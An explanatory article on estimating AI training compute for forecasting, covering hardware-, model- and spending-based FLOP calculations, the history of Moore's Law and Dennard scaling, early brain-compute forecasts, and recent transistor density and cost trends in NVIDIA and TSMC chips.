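# Measuring AI training compute for forecasting: transistor counts, hardware throughput or spending

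## Training compute and the quantities behind it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Many forecasts of AI progress begin by predicting how much compute developers will use to train their largest models in three or ten years. Some forecasters have extrapolated from the number of transistors on a chip, some from the speed of chips, and some from the money that companies spend. Others have estimated the operations used to train each published model and extrapolated the trend. These measures have grown at very different rates, so the choice among them changes the forecast.

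A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (the forward pass). The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and expresses the error as one number, the loss. It then works backward through the function to find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The software repeats these steps over a huge amount of text. Meta pre-trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A second stage, post-training, tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular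 skills such as coding.

Almost all the work in both passes consists of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, and each multiplication or addition is one FLOP. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, which some authors count as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for the research group's database of AI models, counts it as two, as chip specification sheets do. Mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two.

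FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the total to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. The word "compute" can mean either the total or the rate. Older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which sounds like a rate but is a total. It is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

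Forecasters care about total training compute because model quality has tracked it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law across language models of a wide range of sizes. When model size and data are well chosen, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times more again. People in the field think in multiples for this reason, so a 30% error in a compute estimate matters little to them compared with a tenfold error.

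Most people want to forecast something other than loss, and Meta's team also predicted accuracy on a set of exam questions called ARC Challenge. Using training runs of at most 10^22 FLOP, they related compute to loss on those questions. They then related that loss to accuracy, partly using older models, and extrapolated to a run 3,800 times larger. The prediction was only slightly too low.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, gives more practical reasons for using total training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can in principle check it, and it tracks cost. The study also warns that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from extra computation during use. A forecast of training compute must still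 be converted into a forecast of capability, and the weaker link makes that harder.

### Counting from the hardware

One way to get the total is to ask what the chips did:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the figure on the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips.

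Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds). Its total compute is 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The numbers in the example are invented but typical for 2024. NVIDIA lists a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for its H100 chip with 16-bit numbers, almost the same as the invented chip's peak. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s and reported utilisation between 38% and 43%. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs.

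Outsiders rarely have all four factors. For OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT, the company disclosed the type of chip (NVIDIA's V100) and roughly 2,500 chip-days of use. Epoch AI had to assume the number format, which determines the chip's peak throughput, and a utilisation of 30%, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Because such estimates rely on informed guesses, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model itself when it can.

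### Counting from the model

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a famous shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute as 6 operations per parameter per token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, has the clearest derivation. Most of a language model consists of matrices of parameters. For each token in the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations.

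In the backward pass, the software does two calculations for each matrix. It works out how the loss depends on the matrix's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, so that it can do the same calculations for the previous layer. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, so each takes another 2 operations per parameter per token. Adjusting the parameters adds little, because the software does it only once per batch of text.

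Suppose the invented run trained a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.44 × 10^13 tokens. Then 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.44 × 10^13 gives the same 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For the real Llama 3 model, 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta published.

The shortcut leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. The amount of this arithmetic depends on the length of the stretch rather than on the number of parameters. For large models the omission is modest. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one 8,192-token training sequence of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, about 9% more than the shortcut gives. The omission grows with longer texts. In a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, attention becomes the largest part of the computation at around 64,000 tokens.

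Mixture-of-experts models divide their layers into many blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the formula should use the number of parameters active per token. *UberWeb* (2026) does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all its parameters instead of only the active ones raises the estimate of its training compute eighteenfold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

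*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, an export version of the H100. To perform 6 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have had to sustain three times the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, its fastest setting for this kind of work, so that figure can't be right. The lower figure requires only about a third of the 16-bit peak, which is plausible.

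EleutherAI, a research group, writes the two methods as one equation: actual throughput × time = 6 × parameters × tokens. Anyone who knows all but one of the terms can solve for the last. Agreement between the two sides does not always confirm the estimate, because developers normally calculate utilisation by dividing the model's operation count by what the chips could have done at peak. Putting that reported utilisation into the hardware formula just gives the model's operation count again. The DeepSeek check avoids this problem because the chip-hours came from a separate record.

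With either method, the total depends on which computation is included. *Transformative AI and Compute* counts only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give both formulas and allow an error of 30%. For the most capable models, they include more computation, such as that used for privately generated training text, even text that the developer discarded. They exclude failed experiments and safety testing.

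Counting post-training makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, because it took only about 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours. It matters more when developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 chip-hours for that stage in another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1. The factor of 6 doesn't fully apply to reinforcement learning, because producing an attempt needs only forward passes, which take 2 operations per parameter per token.

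### Counting from the money

The third route goes through the budget:

training compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP bought per dollar

This is an identity, true by definition. It splits one hard question into two that people can study separately: how much developers will spend, and how much computation a dollar will buy. The growth factors multiply, so if spending triples in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation as before, training compute grows 4.5-fold.

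The hypothetical run used 10,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or 24 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost $48 million. Dividing its 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP by that cost gives about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The calculation for a single chip gives the same figure, since at 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour that costs $2.

The same arithmetic works for two real runs, DeepSeek-V3 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The Olmo model is dense, and its developers publish unusually full records. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts that model's cost at $2.75 million, also at $2 per chip-hour, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists the tokens and chip-hours.

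| | Invented run | DeepSeek-V3 | Olmo 3 family, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 4 × 10^11 | 3.7 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^10 |
| Training tokens | 1.44 × 10^13 | 1.48 × 10^13 | 6.1 × 10^12 |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 24 million | 2.788 million | 1.376 million |
| Achieved FLOP/s per chip | 4.0 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^14 |
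| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $48 million | $5.6 million | $2.75 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 7.2 × 10^17 | 5.9 × 10^17 | 4.3 × 10^17 |

The hourly price is the same for all three runs, which used similar chips, but FLOP per dollar varies by a factor of 1.7. This difference comes entirely from how much arithmetic each run performed per chip-hour. Olmo's figure is low partly because of how its chip-hours are counted. They correspond to all 1,024 chips for 56 days, a period that seems to include tuning and evaluation stages that add little to the operation count.

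The cost of training is less certain than the chip-hours, because it also depends on an assumed hourly price. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and, at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, a cost of $5.6 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours for the same model, close to the reported figure, but its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed a lower hourly rate. Neither amount is the full cost of developing the model, since DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research and experiments.

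### Where transistors come in

Transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, enter these formulas only indirectly, as one influence on the chip's FLOP/s and price. More transistors allow more arithmetic circuits, which tends to raise peak throughput. But if a chip with twice the transistors has twice the throughput and costs twice as much, throughput per dollar is unchanged.

Throughput can also change while the transistors stay the same. NVIDIA lists the same H100 chip at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 10^12 for 8-bit numbers. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that people often simplify Moore's Law, which concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, into a law about computing performance. Forecasters who do this are also assuming that performance rises in step with transistor counts.

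### Growth factors and doubling times

Forecasters state growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time. For a yearly growth factor g,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, supplies two examples. Growth of 5× per year, its estimate for the training compute of leading language models since 2020, means doubling every 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months. Growth of 1.49× per year, its estimate for AI chip performance per dollar since 2023, means doubling every 21 months or so. To go the other way, raise 2 to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months: a quantity that doubles every 24 months grows 1.41× per year.

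Small differences in these growth rates compound quickly. Over five years, a quantity growing 5× per year increases by a factor of 3,125, while one growing 4× per year increases by a factor of 1,024, so two forecasters using these rates would end up about a factor of three apart. A measure that fluctuates from year to year is therefore a poor basis for a long forecast, even if its latest value is exact.

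Forecasters need a quantity that is steady enough to extrapolate and visible enough to track. Chip makers publish peak throughput on specification sheets, and listed companies report their spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Developers mostly keep parameter counts, token counts and utilisation private. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among the developers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided up its compute.

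## How Moore's Law became a tool for forecasting AI

Moore's Law began as a claim about the cheapest way to make chips. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published it in the magazine *Electronics*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors and the like) a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each. In 1965 the answer was about 50. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

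Making and packaging a chip costs about the same whether it holds 5 components or 10, so for small chips the cost per component falls almost in proportion as the number of components rises. But a defect can ruin a chip, and a chip with more components is more likely to have one. Beyond a certain size, the ruined chips cost more than the crowding saves. In simplified form,

cost per working component = cost per chip ÷ (components per chip × share of chips that work)

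Suppose every chip costs $10 to make, and the share of chips that work is e^(−n/50), where n is the number of components on each chip. With 10 components, 82% of the chips work and each working component costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 37% work, but the cost per component falls to $0.54. With 100 components, 14% work and the cost rises to $0.74. If engineers halve the defect rate, the chip size with the lowest cost per component doubles to 100 components, and that cost halves to $0.27. Moore expected the same kind of shift in real factories. He thought that by 1970 the cost per component would be lowest on chips with about 1,000 components, at a tenth of the 1965 cost.

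By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and the yearly doubling had held. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the causes of the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since the single transistor of 1959. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant using less of the chip for wiring and for the gaps that isolate components.

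Moore expected chips to keep growing and circuit lines to keep shrinking, but he saw little left to gain from better layout. The newest memory chip in his data already packed its components almost as tightly as possible, and he guessed that layout could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His data support this, since larger chips and finer lines had together produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, which is 1.5× per year, or a doubling every 21 months. Forecasters of training compute can use the same method by splitting the trend into its causes and asking which of them can continue.

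The forecast also became a target that the industry pushed its engineers to meet, so the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. This probably made the law steadier, and other quantities may not have a whole industry working to keep them on schedule.

### Why more transistors meant faster computing

Moore counted components, but a forecast of computing also depends on how fast they switch and how much power they use. Moore mentioned in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rules for this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, and engineers now call them Dennard scaling.

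A voltage turns a transistor on and off. Suppose engineers shrink all the transistor's dimensions by a factor κ, lower its voltages by the same factor, and adjust the silicon's chemistry to match. Then:

1. Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² as many fit on the chip.
2. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same. The transistor works as before, with 1/κ of the current.
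3. The time it takes to switch is voltage × capacitance ÷ current, where capacitance is the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt. All three fall by κ, so the switching time also falls by κ.
4. Power is voltage × current, so each transistor uses 1/κ² as much.
5. There are κ² as many transistors, each using 1/κ² as much power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

In practice κ was about 1.4 per generation of chips, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Since 1.4² is about 2, a new chip had twice as many transistors, each up to 1.4 times as fast, for the same power and roughly the same manufacturing cost. It could therefore do up to 2.8 times as much switching per second. While this lasted, a forecaster could safely treat a doubling of transistors as a doubling of computing.

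Dennard's team tested the rules by building transistors at two sizes that differed by a factor of κ = 5, and their behaviour matched the predictions well, except for leakage. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. A little current still flows below the threshold, and how sharply it falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. The team warned in 1974 that this behaviour would not scale.

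About thirty years later, leakage ended Dennard scaling. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls, so engineers could not keep lowering the threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes a chip slower. Supply voltages therefore barely fell after the 130-nanometre generation of chips.

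The effect on heat follows from a short formula:

power per unit area ∝ transistors per unit area × capacitance × clock speed × voltage²

Heat per unit of chip area is proportional to transistor density × capacitance × clock speed × voltage squared. When transistor dimensions shrink by a factor of κ under Dennard's rules, these change by κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1, so heat per unit of area stays constant. If the voltage stays fixed, the product is κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1 = κ², and heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. If the clock speed is also fixed, it still rises by 40%.

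Designers had no room to absorb this because they had already been raising clock speeds by about 2× per generation instead of the 1.4× that the rules allowed. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold since the 1980s, and air cooling had a practical limit of about 130 watts per processor. By 2004, according to the National Research Council, it was becoming infeasible to keep shrinking circuits, lowering voltages and raising clock speeds together. The speed of a single processor had been growing about 100-fold per decade, and the council expected only about 2-fold per decade from then on.

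Transistor counts kept growing. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a 2004 Pentium 4, which had about 125 million transistors, with a later Intel chip that had about 1.4 billion but only a marginally higher clock speed. The later chip does much more computing, mainly by running four processors side by side, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up.

### From the retina to a date

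Some of the best-known early forecasts of AI rest on Moore's Law in its loose, popular sense, as a law about computing performance.

The most careful of them came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it well, and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so the retina's work comes to

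10^6 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Moravec multiplied, and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per unit of volume as the retina does. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* points out that the retina is probably highly optimised, does not learn, and contains less wiring than the brain, and treats Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound. Moravec used chess as a cross-check. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to the game.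 This is weak support, because nobody had measured the fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec based his forecast date on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already reach a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one just to imitate a single person. He judged that human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, so he plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. The doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Extending the curve put 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s.

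The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to work with. Reaching the brain estimate of 100 million MIPS requires 17.6 doublings, which would take until about 2016 at 12 months each, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24 months. A tenfold error in the brain estimate matters less, because it moves the date by three to seven years.

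The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He treated integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over. His estimate of the brain's computing speed was 200 times Moravec's, but he also thought the growth rate was increasing, so he predicted that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 2023. From 2000 on, he also counted a simpler kind of calculation that he took to be at least 100 times cheaper, which by his own reckoning brought the date forward by about six years.

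In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) asked when the best supercomputer, whatever its price, would match the brain's computing power. He used Moravec's estimate of that power as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied the number of neurons, synapses per neuron, firing rate and bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. In the main text, he described Moore's Law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. In a note, he admitted that it was unclear what the law claims and proposed redefining it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

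| | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | about 2023 |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10^14 | best supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10^17 | best supercomputer | 2015–2024 |

None of the three extrapolated transistor counts. They estimated the computing speed needed to run a brain-like program, not the total compute needed to train one. Moravec recognized that training would take more computing power, and imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, learning from large training sets and passing the results on to every copy. But he did not account for this in the date he forecast. Later forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra in 2020, made training compute the main quantity.

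Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, checked Moravec's price curve for the research group AI Impacts. She found that capacity of 10^9 FLOP/s cost about $3, where his curve implied about $1. She estimated that prices were falling tenfold every four years, so after 17 years they were only about two years behind his curve. She converted his brain estimate to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which at her price means about $90,000 of hardware, or $3 an hour to run, still far above Moravec's threshold of $1,000. Grace thought his threshold was much too low, since a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about $1 million. By her standard, human-level hardware was already affordable if Moravec was right about the brain.

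Moravec had become more cautious by then. The Foresight Institute quotes his article in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), where he kept his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain, judged PCs to be at least 10,000 times too slow, and expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Grace quotes him as writing in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take 20 or 30 years. A 10,000-fold gap is 13.3 doublings, so he was now assuming a doubling every 18 to 27 months. At the yearly doubling in his 1998 paper, the gap would have closed in the early 2020s.

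Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown. She and Moravec may have been looking at different hardware. Moravec was writing about home computers that ran at 10,000 MIPS. If each cost $1,000, a capacity of 10^12 operations per second would cost $100,000. The Foresight Institute priced the same capacity at about $2,500 using graphics chips, the predecessors of today's AI chips.

### The argument in four premises

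Spelled out, the argument from Moore's Law to AI goes like this:

1. The number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling at a steady pace.
2. Each doubling makes computing proportionally cheaper.
3. AI projects spend a roughly constant amount on computing, so the compute they use grows as fast as computing gets cheaper.
4. AI capability follows compute, so human-level hardware soon brings human-level AI.

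Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on computing per dollar, so they needed the claims about transistors only as reasons to expect that trend to continue. Kurzweil needed them only for the years up to 2019, because he expected another technology to take over after that.

The assumption of a constant budget failed first, decades before these forecasts appeared. By Moravec's own account, general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, explains that shrinking budgets cancelled out the cheaper computing, as AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. He believed the decline was over, because by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS and budgets had no need to fall further. He was right, but since about 2010 the assumption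 has failed in the other direction, as developers have spent more and more on their largest models and training compute has outgrown Moore's Law.

Dennard scaling, the physical basis for expecting more transistors to make computing cheaper, ended around 2004. Computing still got cheaper, as Grace's prices show, but the gains depended on how designers used the extra transistors and whether the work could run in parallel. The National Research Council also warned that equipment for supplying electricity and removing heat would come to dominate the cost of hardware, and that power already limited performance per dollar for many computers.

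The premise that AI becomes more capable as compute increases is harder to judge. Moravec supported it with examples from robot vision, where programs running at 1 MIPS could track a white line and programs running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Later work on scaling laws also supports it. But the forecasts depend on the stronger claim that human-level AI will arrive soon after human-level hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of human-level hardware in 2005, yet Bostrom wrote in a postscript that year that he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Kurzweil had always held that hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI.

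Very capable AI arrived in the 2020s, so Moravec's date was more accurate than his reasoning. The peak speed of a single H100 chip is roughly ten times his estimate for a brain, and Meta used thousands of these chips to train its largest Llama 3 model. A forecaster who assumed that each AI project would use one $1,000 machine would not have predicted training on that scale.

Transistor growth was the last to slow, but it was slowing by 2020. Slides by the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) show Intel's processors falling behind Moore's Law, and improvements in cost per transistor slowing even faster because chip factories were becoming more expensive.

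## Transistor counts, density and cost

Intel's processors had fallen behind Moore's Law by 2020, yet people still disagree about whether the law has ended. Part of the reason is that they use the name for four different measures:

1. Transistors per die. Factories make many dies at once on a round wafer of silicon and then cut them apart.
2. Transistors per package. The package is the finished product, and it can hold several dies.
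3. Transistors per square millimetre, or density.
4. Cost per transistor.

In 1965, Moore asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component, a question that combined count and cost. Later writers often confuse count with density. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) charts the number of transistors per chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1970, but calls it "transistor density". For most AI chips, the transistor counts per die and per package were the same until NVIDIA put two dies in one package in 2024.

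Three of the four measures have slowed. The exception is the number per package, which has been growing faster.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per die, NVIDIA's data-centre chips | 1.32× per year, 2016–2022 | 1.20× per year, 2022–2026 |
| Transistors per package, same chips | 1.32× per year, 2016–2022 | 1.43× per year, 2022–2026 |
| Density, same chips | 1.26× per year, 2016–2022 | 1.21× per year, 2022–2026 |
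| Density, leading manufacturing processes | 1.41× per year, mid-1990s to 2014 | 1.08× per year, 2020–2025 |
| Cost per transistor | fell 20–30% per year until about 2012 | between no change and a 9% fall per year |

### From the P100 to Rubin

NVIDIA publishes a transistor count for each of its main data-centre chips. It says the newest, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two dies. NVIDIA has not given exact die areas for its last two chips, the B200 and Rubin. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives around 800 mm² for each Rubin die. The table uses the same area for the B200, which is an assumption.

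| Chip | Year | Dies | Transistors per package | Transistors per die | Die area | Density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 15.3 billion | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 25 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 21.1 billion | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 26 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54.2 billion | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion | about 800 mm² | about 130 |
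| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | 168 billion | about 800 mm² | about 210 |

Between the H100 and the B200, the transistor count per package grew 2.6-fold in two years, faster than Moore's Law predicts. The count per die grew only 1.3-fold, much slower than predicted. People can therefore use the same two chips to argue that Moore's Law is alive or dead, depending on which count they choose.

From the P100 to the H100, when every chip had one die, the transistor count doubled about every 30 months. From the H100 to Rubin, the count per package doubled every 23 months, while the count per die doubled every 45 months.

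Growth in transistor counts can be split into its causes, as Moore did in 1975. Rubin has 22 times as many transistors as the P100, with a factor of 2 from the second die, 1.3 from larger dies and 8.4 from higher density. But the V100 had 38% more transistors than the P100 at almost the same density, so NVIDIA got nearly all of that increase by making the die bigger.

NVIDIA has little room to make its dies larger. A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, and it can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at a time. NVIDIA's dies have been close to this limit since 2017. The B200 got around it by adding a second die, but two dies use twice as much silicon, so this doesn't make each transistor cheaper. Doubling the silicon again would take four dies. HWCooling mentions unconfirmed reports that NVIDIA planned a four-die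 version of Rubin and cancelled it because of technical problems.

The industry expects packages to keep growing. 3D InCites' *Trillion Transistors at IEDM* (2024) describes a goal of a trillion transistors, which engineers hope to reach by joining more dies and eventually by stacking transistors on top of one another. Whether Rubin has already passed a trillion depends on whether memory is counted. Its package also contains stacks of memory chips, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* puts at another 2.5 trillion transistors.

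### Why density is growing more slowly

Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length, such as 5 nm or 3 nm, but the names stopped matching any real dimension long ago. In Intel's 14 nm process, for example, the silicon fins that form the transistors stood 42 nm apart (Holt, 2016, *Moore's Law*).

For decades, each new generation of chip manufacturing technology shrank transistors enough to double their density. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) reports that a new generation arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years from then until 2014. Density at the leading edge could therefore grow 1.26× per year in the first period and 1.41× in the second.

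TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, now gains much less density from each new process generation. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* reports a density gain of about 1.3× from the company's 5 nm process, from 2020, to N3E, a version of its 3 nm process. TSMC reports a further gain of a little over 1.15× for N2, the 2 nm process that entered production in late 2025. Together these gains come to about 1.5× in five years, or 1.08× per year, a rate at which density takes about nine years to double. The next process, A16, should be only 7–10% denser than an improved version of N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*.

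TSMC's figures are for a chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. SRAM is the fast memory that shares a die with the logic, and it has almost stopped shrinking. If a new process halved the area of the logic and changed nothing else, a 100 mm² chip would shrink to 25 + 30 + 20 = 75 mm². Its density would rise only 1.33-fold, even though the logic became twice as dense.

James reported in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that SRAM cells were no smaller in N3E than in the 5 nm process. Reports on N2 conflict. Tom's Hardware, writing before TSMC presented the process, expected the cell to shrink from 0.021 to about 0.0175 µm². LaPedus, covering a later and more detailed TSMC presentation in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reported that the cell was still 0.021 µm², which is probably right. TSMC fit about 10% more memory into each square millimetre by shrinking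 the circuitry around the cells. This method can't provide much more improvement, because the cells already fill about 80% of the area at 0.021 µm².

Logic is also getting closer to physical limits. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* explains that at atomic scale the gate loses control of the current, so more of it leaks. Engineers have responded by changing the transistor's shape. In N2, for example, the gate surrounds the silicon on all sides. A 2023 Asterisk essay cites an estimate that once gates are only 4–5 nm long, heat will be enough to switch transistors on and off at random. Other materials might allow smaller gates, but nobody knows how to mass-produce chips from them yet.

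Such small features are also hard to print, because light blurs details much smaller than its wavelength. Factories can get around this by printing one layer in several passes, which James gives as a reason 3 nm chips cost more to make.

The transistor density of NVIDIA's chips has grown faster than TSMC's figures suggest. It rose 2.1-fold between the H100 and Rubin, although Rubin's 3 nm process is only one full generation ahead of the H100's. This is probably partly because AI chips contain more logic than TSMC's standard mix. Design also matters. The B200 uses a refined version of the H100's process, yet it has 30% more transistors on a die of about the same size. A forecaster who knows only how fast the manufacturing process is improving can therefore misjudge the next chip's density by a wide margin.

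### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

The cost of a transistor is the product of two things:

cost per transistor = cost per mm² of silicon × mm² per transistor

Flamm found that the cost of processing a given area of silicon used to stay nearly constant. Each new process raised it, but occasional moves to larger wafers brought it back down. With that cost constant and the area per transistor halving every generation, transistors got about 21% cheaper per year when generations came every three years, and almost 30% cheaper per year when they came every two. The industry last moved to larger wafers around 2002. It had expected to move again in about 2012 but did not.

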